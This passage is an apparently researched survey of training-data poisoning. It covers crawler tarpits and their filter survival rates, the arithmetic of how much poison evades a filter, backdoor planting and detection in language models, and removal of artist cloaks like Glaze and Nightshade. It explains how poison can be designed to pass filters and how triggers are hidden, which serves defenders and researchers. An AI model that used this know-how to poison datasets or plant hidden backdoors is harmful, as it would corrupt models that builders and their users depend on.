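*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a test crawler's progress through Iocaine and through an ordinary website with pages of similar size and the same number of links per page. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine's maze, each request turned up an average of 4.37 new addresses, and 5,053 were still unvisited when the researchers stopped the crawler at 1,500 requests. A crawler with no limit of its own would have continued indefinitely.

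Large AI companies' crawlers can make many millions of requests to a single site of generated pages. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a fictitious company's website with a practically unlimited supply of such pages. The site published a valid robots.txt file and did nothing to slow or block visitors. In five months it answered a billion requests, including 248 million from Alibaba's Qwen crawler, 151 million from OpenAI's GPTBot and 63 million from Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

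Even so, the expense to these companies was probably small. One log entry Silvers shows is for a page of about 23 kilobytes. At that size, a billion pages would total 23 terabytes, spread over five months and several companies. Serving the pages also burdens the website's owner. Qwen's traffic overwhelmed the server at one point, and Silvers depended on donated computing power and bandwidth. An overview from United Nations University also lists server strain and energy use among the drawbacks of tarpits. Nepenthes responds slowly to reduce the burden on its owner, but this also limits how much text a crawler collects.

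Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) announced AI Labyrinth, which uses a similar maze for a different purpose. Cloudflare handles web traffic for other people's sites, and its customers can turn the feature on for free. When Cloudflare suspects that a visitor is an unauthorised scraper, it adds hidden links to the page that lead to a series of AI-written pages. It prepares these pages in advance and, to avoid spreading misinformation, bases them on real scientific facts unrelated to the site. It also marks them so that search engines won't list them.

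Cloudflare also uses AI Labyrinth to identify bots. People can't see the links, and nobody is likely to read four pages deep into irrelevant material, so a visitor who does is almost certainly a program. Cloudflare adds what it learns to the detection system that protects all its customers. It uses decoy pages instead of blocking scrapers because an operator whose scraper is blocked knows to try something else. AI Labyrinth doesn't count as poisoning, since the pages are accurate and Cloudflare isn't trying to make models worse. If the pages did end up in a training set, they would probably do little harm.

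### How public filters treat false and meaningless pages

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether pages from these tools would pass the filters in public curation pipelines. Along with the two tarpits, they examined the corrupted text and code that the Poison Fountain campaign supplies. They collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026, and three reviewers checked a sample of 322 for false statements, misused or invented programming functions, and broken logic. The reviewers found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. One program recorded an empty value precisely when it had real data to save. A baseball report described a game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

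The code passed the filters for StarCoder2, an open code-writing model, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for unfiltered code from GitHub, the main public site for sharing software. Filtering barely changed the proportion of defective code, and 65.2% of the checked files that passed were defective. The filters remove duplicates, automatically generated files and files with very long lines, but they don't run the programs or check their logic.

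This result applies only to code that gets into a public repository, because StarCoder2 doesn't take its code from crawled web pages. Someone would have to upload Poison Fountain's output first. Another tool already automates the uploading, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much of the uploaded code reaches a training set.

For text, the results varied widely between three public pipelines that all start from Common Crawl:

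| Type of text | DCLM | FineWeb | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 2.0% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Poison Fountain's text survived the FineWeb and C4 filters at a higher rate than the average web page, mainly because only about 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English. Among pages that passed the language check, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4.

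DCLM rejected nearly all the Poison Fountain text, and 97% of those removals came from a single rule, which requires most of the words on a page to contain a letter. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols. The rule removed real documentation even more often, so the high rejection rate doesn't show that DCLM recognised the errors in the poisoned text. C4 doesn't use this rule, and it let through about half of each kind of text.

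The learned quality scores were no better at detecting the errors. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the earlier steps and applied DCLM's quality classifier directly, it rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

Small changes in formatting greatly affected how much meaningless text survived filtering. The researchers rebuilt the page format of a blogger's homemade tarpit and filled it with meaningless Markov text. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of these pages when the paragraphs ended with normal punctuation, but only 16.4% when they didn't.

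Zhang and colleagues also tested examples from three published poisoning attacks that had worked on other models, including one that plants a backdoor in code-completion software. The poisoned examples passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts. These public pipelines filter documents by form, and none of them checks whether the content is true.

### How much has got through so far

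Very little of this material has turned up in public datasets so far. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026 for pages from eight sites known from Reddit posts to use such tools. They found 564 distinct documents, all from three sites run by the tools' own developers: 495 from the Nepenthes maze, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. An independent website that used Poison Fountain didn't appear in the archive.

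The count is incomplete. The researchers left out another 4,353 archived documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer because no post in their data had mentioned those sites. They also couldn't find Poison Fountain's output elsewhere by searching for known passages, because it generates new text for every request. This variation gets its pages past duplicate removal, whereas the blogger's tarpit reused pages so often that 179 saved copies contained only 55 different documents.

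FineWeb is a finished training dataset as well as a pipeline, so Zhang and colleagues could check whether it contained any tarpit pages. In the parts built from two 2025 crawls, which together hold more than 443 million documents, they found one page from Nepenthes. The page includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter was 98.5% confident that it was English. The two crawls had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and FineWeb kept 3% of such pages in the researchers' tests, so they would have expected to find about one. This suggests that their reconstruction of the pipeline is realistic.

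Fourteen documents from Poison Fountain are far too few to make a model worse in general, which would take millions by the estimate in the previous section. They also wouldn't work as a backdoor, because random errors don't teach a model to respond to a particular trigger. The numbers seem to be low more because crawlers have saved few of the pages than because filters have removed them.

### What remains unknown about private pipelines

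Nobody outside the large AI companies has tested the pipelines those companies use. Graf and colleagues used the filters from a single open project, and Zhang and colleagues tested four public pipelines. The results probably carry over to some extent, since most known pipelines share the same basic steps. But a large company could do much more than a public project. It could exclude a website after finding millions of generated pages on it, have a strong model read suspicious documents, or run code to see whether it works.

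Private crawlers may also collect more poisoned pages than Common Crawl does. OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers together requested more than 210 million pages from Silvers's fictitious company, and outsiders can't tell whether any of those pages ended up in a training set.

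## What filters can and cannot detect

The public filters described in the previous section select pages by their form, so false statements pass about as easily as true ones. A corpus builder could add a filter designed to detect poison. Its usefulness would depend on how rare the poison is as well as on its accuracy.

### The arithmetic of rare poison

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, enough to plant a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Suppose also that a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones (its false-positive rate).

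| | Flagged and discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 225 | 25 |
| Clean documents | about 10 million | about 990 million |

Only about one in 44,000 flagged documents is poison. Checking them by hand, at a minute each, would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work, so the builder would have to discard them all unread. Losing 1% of the corpus may be acceptable, since ordinary filtering discards far more, but the lost documents would be the clean pages that most resemble poison, and some might be valuable.

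The 25 poisoned documents that remain are probably too few to plant the backdoor, because even 100 failed in the experiments. However, a poisoner who expects the filter can publish ten times as much. If 2,500 poisoned documents reach the filter, 250 get through. In general, when a filter catches a share s of the poison, the poisoner has to supply

1 / (1 − s)

times as many documents to deliver the same dose.

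| Share caught (s) | Cost multiplier | Documents needed for 250 to get through |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 500 |
| 90% | 10 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 100 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 250,000 |

By the estimate in the previous section, which includes losses in crawling and ordinary filtering, a poisoner needs about 6,300 comments on other people's websites to get 250 into a training set. A filter that also removed 90% of the poisoned documents would raise that to 63,000, which is still possible with automated accounts. Degrading a model's general quality would take about 60 million documents instead of six million, and few people could supply either number. The filter therefore helps more against an attack that already requires a huge number of documents. It doesn't stop a poisoner who can produce ten times as much. Whether anyone would do so depends on what the attack is worth to them, which is covered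 later with the game models.

The formula assumes that the filter has the same chance of catching each document, independently of the others, which may not be true of real campaigns. If all 2,500 documents contain the same odd phrase, a filter that learns the phrase can remove every one, and publishing more copies only makes the phrase easier to notice. But if the poisoner finds a form of poison that the filter doesn't recognise, the filter may catch almost none of the documents.

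### Poison designed to pass the filter

The best-known demonstration of this came before large language models. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied simple classifiers, including one that sorted emails from Enron into spam and legitimate mail. They protected the training data with five kinds of anomaly detector. One removed examples far from the average of their class, and another removed examples far from their nearest neighbours.

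These detectors defeated all the existing attacks that the researchers tried, none of which tried to avoid detection. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to evade the detectors. They placed poisoned examples close together so that none looked isolated, and searched for the most damaging examples that stayed within the detectors' thresholds. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% for the spam classifier and from 12% to 29% for a classifier of film reviews.

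An anomaly detector works well against accidental errors, which occur independently of one another, but a poisoner can coordinate poisoned examples so that each looks normal and the damage comes from their combined effect.

Unlike someone publishing web pages, the simulated poisoner knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test questions, although Koh and colleagues found that strong attacks were still possible without the test questions. A 3% dose is also very large for web-scale training, and the models were linear classifiers, which are far simpler than language models. We therefore can't infer from the result how much damage the same approach could do to a chatbot. It does mean that a filter's success against poisoners who ignore it is weak evidence that it would stop attacks designed to evade it.

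### Looking for what an attack needs

Researchers have since repeated this pattern with more capable filters. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering as an arms race in which attackers optimise their poison against one detection criterion after another. They can do this because an attack often works without the feature a detector looks for. For example, if a filter looks for captions that don't match their pictures, a poisoner can write captions that do match and still teach the model a false association.

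Their remedy is to look for something the poisoner can't remove without weakening the attack. A small amount of poison can change a model only if many examples change it in the same way, which may leave a pattern across the dataset even when every example looks normal.

TraceGuard, a filter for datasets of images and text, looks for such patterns before training begins. For each image-text pair, it finds the most similar images and checks whether their texts are also similar, then finds the most similar texts and checks their images. It also looks for phrases that recur across the dataset and tests whether deleting a phrase would make a text fit its neighbours better. It uses six such measures to rank the pairs in several ways, then looks for pairs near the top of more than one ranking. The number it removes depends on how clearly the suspicious group stands out, so the builder doesn't need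 to know how much poison there is.

To test the idea behind the method, the researchers compared weaker and stronger versions of five attacks with the same amount of poison. As they had predicted, the stronger versions stood out more on these measures.

Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The best rival filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. In 13 of the 19 set-ups, the attack succeeded no more than 1% of the time after filtering.

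However, catching most of the poison didn't always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate hardly changed, going from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison reduced it to 1.6%. The poisoner had evidently supplied much more poison than the attack needed, as in the arithmetic above.

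Li and colleagues also tested poisoners who knew how TraceGuard worked. In one case, evading detection greatly weakened the attack, as their theory predicts. Changing both the images and the wording cut the share of poison caught to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without a filter from 87% to 8%. Evasion weakened another attack less. With two alternative wordings, TraceGuard caught only 12.7% of the poison, and the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time after filtering, up from 1.6% for the original version.

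The rarity of poison is a bigger problem in web-scale data. On one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5%. In the worked example, poison makes up 250 of a billion documents, or 0.000025%, which is 200,000 times less than 5%. A pattern across so few documents may be very hard to distinguish from all the harmless patterns in the corpus. TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of the data from clean single-source datasets and 20% from a clean mixture of sources, which is closer to a web corpus. Nobody has shown that the method works on text alone or at the scale of pretraining.

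### Poison that looks like useful data

Filters can fail on much smaller datasets too, even when poison is far more common. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested this by adding 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean ones, all mathematics questions and answers of the kind that members of the public contribute for fine-tuning. The poison was meant to make the fine-tuned model reveal other contributors' questions, but each poisoned example was an ordinary exchange about mathematics.

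The researchers tried three anomaly detectors, each on the questions, the answers and both together, and also asked a language model to judge every example. Five of these ten tests caught no poison. The best detector caught 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another caught 40%, but only 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, about the same as picking at random. The language-model judge caught 4.1%.

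Even the best of these detectors would be of little use on the open web, because with the same error rates it would catch 97 of the 250 poisoned documents in the worked example and discard about 13 million clean ones.

Knowing about an attack may not help either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that some fine-tuning poison survived all 11 data-level defences tested, although its effect depends on its share of the dataset.

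Filtering is still useful despite these failures. The language-model judges in the Draganov study removed every poisoned example from several cruder attacks. A filter can therefore force poisoners to use more careful methods, and some won't have the skill or patience for them. But poisoned documents share no single property that a better filter could learn to detect, because a document's harm can depend on what else is in the dataset.

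### Whether a backdoor can stay secret

A further worry is that poisoners who can evade detection could also plant a backdoor that nobody else could ever work out. In cryptography, the holder of a secret key can produce valid digital signatures, but other people can't learn to forge them however many they see. A backdoor with this property would respond to triggers that only the poisoner could make. Blocking one trigger would achieve nothing, because the poisoner could always make another.

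Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that poisoners can't do this if the secret rule enters training only through the labels on the poisoned examples. A label here records whether an input is a trigger, and the training data conveys it by pairing triggers with the malicious response and other inputs with a normal one. The proof is short:

1. The poisoner chooses a rule V. For any input x, V(x) is 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't.
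2. The poisoner applies the rule to a number of inputs, m, and puts the labelled examples into the training data. Training sees V only through these labels.
3. Training succeeds, which means that the backdoor fails to respond to only a small share of triggers, ε₁, and responds wrongly to only a small share of other inputs, ε₀.
4. The finished model can now be used to predict the rule. Let h(x) be 1 if the backdoor responds to x and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that this prediction is wrong is at most

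   ε₁ × P(x is a trigger) + ε₀ × P(x is not a trigger).

5. Training has therefore learned V from m labelled examples. A defender who has the same number of labelled examples, drawn in the same way, can run the same training and obtain an equally good copy of the rule.

For example, if half of all inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and responds wrongly to 2% of other inputs, the copy will be wrong about 6% of the time.

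Conversely, training can't install a rule that is too complicated for any efficient method to learn from examples. A secret key doesn't help the poisoner. A defender who can inspect the model's input will see any key that has to appear there, and a key stored in the weights got there through the labels, so the proof still applies.

Kaneko tested both halves of the argument on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoor classified new lists correctly 86–94% of the time, and a defender with as many labelled examples did so 85–93% of the time. In the other, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The models largely memorised their training examples, but on new lists the poisoner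 and the defender both did no better than chance. In tests of three published attacks based on grammar, writing style and word choice, the defender's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the poisoner's.

The theorem assumes the defender already has enough labelled examples, including triggers. It doesn't show how to find them, and Kaneko notes that a poisoner can make this hard by choosing rare or well-hidden triggers. The theorem also doesn't show how to tell whether a model has a backdoor, or how to remove one. For a corpus builder with 250 poisoned documents among a billion, finding the examples is most of the problem, because someone who could find and label them could also delete them.

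The theorem is more useful once a builder has found something suspicious. Kaneko started with only the backdoored model, the malicious response to look for, and an existing search method that proposed possible triggers. Kaneko then tested these triggers on the model. When the backdoor required one or two particular phrases, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight phrases, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed.

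Cryptographically protected backdoors exist, but planting one requires more access to the model than publishing web pages gives. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a digital-signature check in a model by modifying the model directly. Other researchers later built cryptographic functions into a language model's weights. The theorem doesn't cover these methods because the model doesn't have to learn the secret rule from labelled examples. They are a concern for anyone who downloads a model from a stranger or has to worry about a dishonest employee.

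### Provenance and trusted sources

A builder who can't judge a document by its content might judge it by its origin. Provenance records show where each document came from, when the builder collected it and how it has changed since. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, recommend careful data sourcing and checks on the origin of models as part of a wider defence. Their report reviews a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. They also say that no single organisation can fully vet the public datasets and outside models it uses. Draganov and colleagues call for provenance records too, but neither group measured how much poison such records would stop.

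The best evidence for provenance is probably the use of hashes in image datasets, but ordinary web pages have no trusted original to check against. A provenance record can confirm which website a page came from, but not that the page is true. It can be misleading when a poisoner comments on a respected site, because it shows the site's name and not the commenter's.

Provenance is more clearly useful after an attack. If a builder discovers one poisoned page, good records let the builder find other pages from the same source and work out which models were trained on them.

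Using only trusted sources would avoid much of the problem, but there isn't enough trusted text to replace the web. Dropping ordinary web pages would remove about three quarters of a pretraining mix like Olmo 3's. Even Wikipedia is open to well-timed false edits. It is more practical to rely on trusted sources only where a few documents could do the most harm, such as in fine-tuning or on obscure subjects.

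### Audits after training

A builder can examine the finished model instead of a billion documents. False alarms then do much less damage. In the worked example, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly discards ten million documents, whereas a false alarm about a model leads to an investigation.

The IARPA programme, which began in 2020, is the longest test of this approach. Reese and colleagues report that its teams relied on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but much less effective on large models than on small ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to find an input that activates its backdoor. It takes much more computing power but was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. For large language models, however, Reese and colleagues say that the huge number of possible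 inputs makes the traditional methods infeasible. They also describe completely removing a known backdoor as an unsolved problem.

More recent methods narrow the search. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. Given only the special markers that normally surround a chat message, such a model may repeat parts of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner extracts this text, picks out suspicious phrases and checks whether they affect the model as a trigger would. The search is also easier because backdoors often respond to just part of the trigger.

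Microsoft reports that the scanner was effective, with few false alarms, on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and is less reliable when the response varies, as with a backdoor for writing insecure code. It may also fail when the trigger is a subject or a style of writing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) took a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter and tested whether sampling the model's memorised text would reveal it. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

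The largest recent test suggests that finding an unknown trigger is still difficult. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) created about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the auditor had the weights and knew what bad behaviour to look for, but had no access to the training data. Automated searches that used a model's internal calculations to build a trigger never found the planted one, but they did find other strings that made the model misbehave.

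The researchers did better with a simpler method. They tried about 24,000 words and word fragments in turn and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had deliberately included it in the list, and a real auditor couldn't be sure that the list contained the trigger. Trying every pair of items from the list would mean testing 576 million combinations. Some models also produced the bad behaviour in response to so many random words that the trigger didn't stand out.

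The search may be unnecessary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that part of a trigger can often be read from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The method's top candidate, from a vocabulary of at least 49,152 tokens, was often a token from the trigger. Someone who controls the training and knows about the method can hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor. A web poisoner doesn't control the training, so the method may work better against poisoned pages than against a dishonest model supplier. But the published tests used fine-tuned models, and a backdoor learned during pretraining may be harder to detect in the weights.

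Auditors can also question the model directly. When Draganov and colleagues asked models about their favourite things, a language-model judge flagged the answers as odd in every test of models with a simple planted preference. It also flagged 30% of tests of a clean model. The method worked much less well when a trigger controlled the preference.

A successful audit could make up for some of the weaknesses of filtering. A builder that knows the trigger and has kept the corpus can easily find the 250 documents that were impossible to pick out from a billion, and delete them before training the next model. This doesn't repair the current model, and it works only if there is a distinctive trigger to search for. If a model has learned to prefer one brand of car, a search may return thousands of pages praising that brand, with no way to separate the planted pages from the sincere ones, which may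 be the majority.

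## Image cloaks and protected code: why the order of moves matters

Artists can protect their paintings with cloaks, small changes that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on the images. A filter handles poison by discarding documents, so it doesn't help a corpus builder who wants a particular artist's cloaked paintings. The builder has to remove the cloaks instead, and has plenty of time to work out how, because the artist can't alter copies the builder already has.

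Whoever adapts last therefore has the advantage. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, made this argument about Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that people can use to cloak photographs of their faces before posting them online. A facial recognition system built from the cloaked photographs should associate the person with the wrong features and so fail to recognise them in an ordinary photograph, such as one from a security camera.

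### The last-mover argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A user can't change a photograph after a company has copied it.
2. Faces change slowly. A system trained on photographs of someone aged 20 can still recognise the person at 30, so old photographs stay useful for years.
3. The company chooses its training method after collecting the photographs, and can choose again whenever a better method appears.
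4. The new method doesn't have to resist every possible cloak, only the ones in photographs the company already has.
5. Once it has such a method, the company can train on the old photographs and ignore newer ones until it can defeat their cloaks too.

A cloak must therefore work against every future method for as long as the person's face stays recognisable. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that an arms race isn't even possible. In an arms race, each side can recover from the other's latest improvement, but a better cloak protects only new photographs, and the company can still identify the person from the old ones.

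The company doesn't have to wait for better methods. The cloaking tools are public, so it can cloak some photographs itself and train a system to cope with them. Users can't respond in the same way, because they never see the company's system and don't know whether their cloaks worked.

The researchers tested both approaches on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each test, they cloaked all the collected photographs of one celebrity and checked whether the system recognised that person in uncloaked ones. A standard system's error rate, averaged over 20 celebrities, was 55–77% depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people whose photographs were not cloaked.

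They then ran the tools on photographs of half the celebrities and trained the system to treat cloaked and uncloaked versions alike. After that, it recognised people who had used cloaks as well as it recognised anyone else. A separate detector found cloaked photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, even for people it hadn't trained on.

Switching to a different recognition system could also defeat a cloak. The April 2021 version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate in the system it was designed against, but failed against a newer one called MagFace. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a system that the researchers adapted from CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose image model. However, MagFace came out a month before that version of Fawkes, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey. These results therefore show that cloaks can fail against systems they weren't designed for, which isn't quite the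 same as failing against future ones. A test on general image recognition is better evidence about future systems, because misleading images made with the best models of 2015 fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

Updating the tool didn't restore protection. When half of a person's photographs had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the updated one, the system the update was designed to fool made errors only 6% of the time. Even one uncloaked photograph could greatly weaken the protection, and many people already have uncloaked photographs online. The tests used tidy datasets with one person cloaking at a time, which may have made the company's task easier than it would be in practice.

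### How Glaze and Nightshade work

Glaze, from the University of Chicago, applies a similar idea to artistic style. A forger can imitate an artist by fine-tuning an image generator such as Stable Diffusion on 10 to 20 of the artist's pictures. The generator first compresses each picture into numbers that represent its main features. Glaze slightly changes the pixels so that those numbers resemble those of a picture in another style. The Glaze Project gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks the same to people but resembles a Jackson Pollock to the model. A forger who fine-tunes on such pictures should get the wrong style. In *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, 92% of the artists surveyed considered the changes small.

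Glaze protects one artist's style from people who fine-tune their own copies of a model. Its makers designed a second tool, Nightshade, to degrade the original model's output for everyone who uses it, one subject at a time. A Nightshade picture of a car looks like a car and has a caption about a car, but the model's compressed version of it resembles a cow. After training on enough of these pictures, the model draws cows when people ask for cars.

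*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) found that poisoning is practical when it targets a narrow subject. LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset widely used to train image generators, has 600 million captioned images, but more than 92% of the concepts in its captions appear with fewer than 240,000 images each. A poisoner has to outweigh only the clean images of the target concept and closely related concepts.

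Corrupting a concept with wrongly captioned pictures took 500 to 1,000 examples. Nightshade needed fewer than 100 in Stable Diffusion XL, and 50 were likely to be enough to make the model produce cows when asked for cars. It needed fewer because its pictures all push the model in the same direction, whereas ordinary pictures of a subject vary so much that their effects partly cancel out. The damage also spread to related subjects, so that poisoning "fantasy art" affected pictures of dragons. After 250 attacks on different concepts, the model could no longer produce meaningful images of anything. At 100 pictures per attack, that would take 25,000 pictures.

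### Removing the cloaks

People soon found ways round Glaze. Spawning's *We tested Glaze art cloaking* reported bypassing it in less than an hour, although Spawning runs an opt-out scheme that offers artists a different kind of protection. IMPRESS, a method for removing the cloak, followed in late 2023. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), Glaze's makers objected that the inventors of IMPRESS had relied on automated scores instead of human judges, and that the method worked poorly on contemporary artists' work.

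Hönig, Rando and colleagues addressed both objections in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They protected pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze or a similar tool (Mist or Anti-DreamBooth), then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 pictures per artist, with and without first trying to remove the cloaks. For each of ten prompts, five people compared an image from a model trained on protected art with one from a model trained on unprotected art. People should prefer the image from protected art 50% of the time if the cloaks had no effect, and close to 0% of the time if they worked perfectly.

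The best single method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a picture, then runs it through an ordinary tool for enlarging images, which replaces the noise with plausible detail. Its median success rate was above 40% for all three tools, and it worked about equally well on historical and contemporary artists. Glaze also offered less protection than expected even without any attempt to remove it. When Hönig and colleagues used a standard fine-tuning program, people preferred the image from protected art 30% of the time, compared with the rate of 10% at most that they calculated was implied by the results in the original Glaze paper.

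A rate slightly above 40% means that people still preferred images from unprotected art in most comparisons, so the cloaks still had some effect. The gap disappeared when the researchers tried four methods on each image and kept the best result. This compares the best of four attempts with a single attempt, but a real forger could also try all four. The judges were online workers, because most artists the researchers approached didn't want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses.

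Glaze's makers responded with version 2.1, which they had adjusted to resist noisy upscaling. Within months, *GLEAN* (2024) described a removal method trained on pictures protected by that version and reported promising results.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built *LightShed*, a more general remover, by running the public tools on ordinary pictures and training a model to recognise the changes. LightShed estimates what the cloak looks like and, if it finds one, subtracts it from the picture. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones, and it also worked on Glaze. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this success to the cloaks being simpler and more regular than the pictures they protect.

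With so few false alarms, a builder could scan a whole dataset for Nightshade without discarding many clean pictures. Artists might even welcome detection alone, because if builders discarded every cloaked picture, Nightshade would work as an opt-out signal that builders had a selfish reason to respect. But a builder that can remove the cloak no longer has that reason.

Newer removal methods don't need special training. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, prompted general-purpose image models to remove the noise from protected pictures. The method defeated or weakened six kinds of protection, including watermarks and cloaks against deepfakes, but they didn't test it on Glaze or Nightshade.

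In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. An automatic classifier listed Van Gogh among its three best guesses for only 1.3% of the model's images. That share rose to 48.2% when the researchers first cleaned the paintings with a specialised removal method, and to 74.6% when they cleaned them with the general-purpose model FLUX. Even with FLUX, Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess for only 4.1% of the images.

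More capable image models were generally better at removing protection. Old cloaks may therefore weaken as image generators improve, even if nobody sets out to defeat them. Designing a cloak to resist this attack didn't help much. When Pleimling and colleagues built one of the removal models into the design of a cloak against face manipulation, only 17% of the test images stayed protected after the attack.

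They also found that LightShed performed poorly against Mist. However, participants in that test showed no significant preference between images based on unprotected pictures and images based on pictures still protected by Mist. If Mist had so little effect, the test can't show much about how well LightShed removes it.

### Whether imperfect protection is worth having

The Glaze Project team accepts that others can break Glaze. On their website, they say it is not a permanent solution and cite the paper by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. In a reply to Hönig and colleagues, they compare Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though they need constant updates. They argue that artists understand this and will apply new versions to their pictures as needed.

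The comparison is only partly convincing. An updated spam filter protects an inbox from the next message, and the old messages no longer matter, but an updated Glaze doesn't protect copies people have already made. Still, the last-mover argument assumes that someone has kept an old copy. A company that crawls the web probably has, but a forger working at home may download whatever is on the artist's website today. Replacing the pictures there could stop some of these forgers.

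The reply also points out that noisy upscaling removes some of the original picture along with the cloak, especially in faces, textured art and high-contrast work. The effect varies between artists, but lost detail doesn't seem to have spoiled most of the imitations in the study by Hönig and colleagues, because people judged style and image quality separately and the results were very similar.

Hönig and colleagues also argue that weak protection may be worse than none if it persuades artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze Project replies that artists are losing income now and that temporary protection is valuable while they wait for the law to catch up.

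Nightshade's makers judge success differently. They want to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that paying artists becomes a realistic alternative, according to a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Nightshade a new tool artists can use to poison AI models* (2024). Ben Zhao, who helped lead the work, said in the University of Chicago's *Fighting back against AI piracy* that the tool was meant to give copyright "a little bit of teeth".

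On this view, artists don't need Nightshade to be impossible to remove. They need the following to be true:

cost of cleaning + cost of any remaining damage > cost of licences

A builder can't tell in advance which pictures are poisoned, so a small number of artists can force it to scan all of them. But scanning may still be much cheaper than licensing. Suppose, for illustration, that scanning costs a hundredth of a cent per picture and licensing costs ten cents. For five billion pictures, scanning would cost $500,000, close to the $600,000 that the first version of Stable Diffusion reportedly cost to train, and licensing would cost $500 million. Nightshade would therefore make licensing the better choice only if it left a lot of damage after cleaning, or if the builder needed only a small, valuable set of pictures. Neither its makers nor its critics seem to have measured these costs.

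### Code that still runs

Programmers who want to protect their code have less freedom than artists, because a small change can stop a program from working. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem with a tool called FunPoison. It inserts short, harmless statements taken from real programs, along with lines that make trivial use of their results so that clean-up software doesn't delete them as unused. The program behaves as before, but a model trained on it learns to write the pointless statements, often in code that doesn't work.

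The researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100,000 Java functions, then measured how many programming tasks it solved on the first attempt.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31% |
| Clean code | 38% |
| 10% of functions poisoned | 20% |
| 10% with the same statements in branches that never run | 38% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse than it was before when a tenth of the data was poisoned. The same statements did no harm in branches that never run. Perhaps the model learned to associate them with those branches and didn't reproduce them elsewhere.

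All 984 poisoned test programs compiled and behaved as before. The researchers also modified 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, and the library still passed all of its 57,764 tests.

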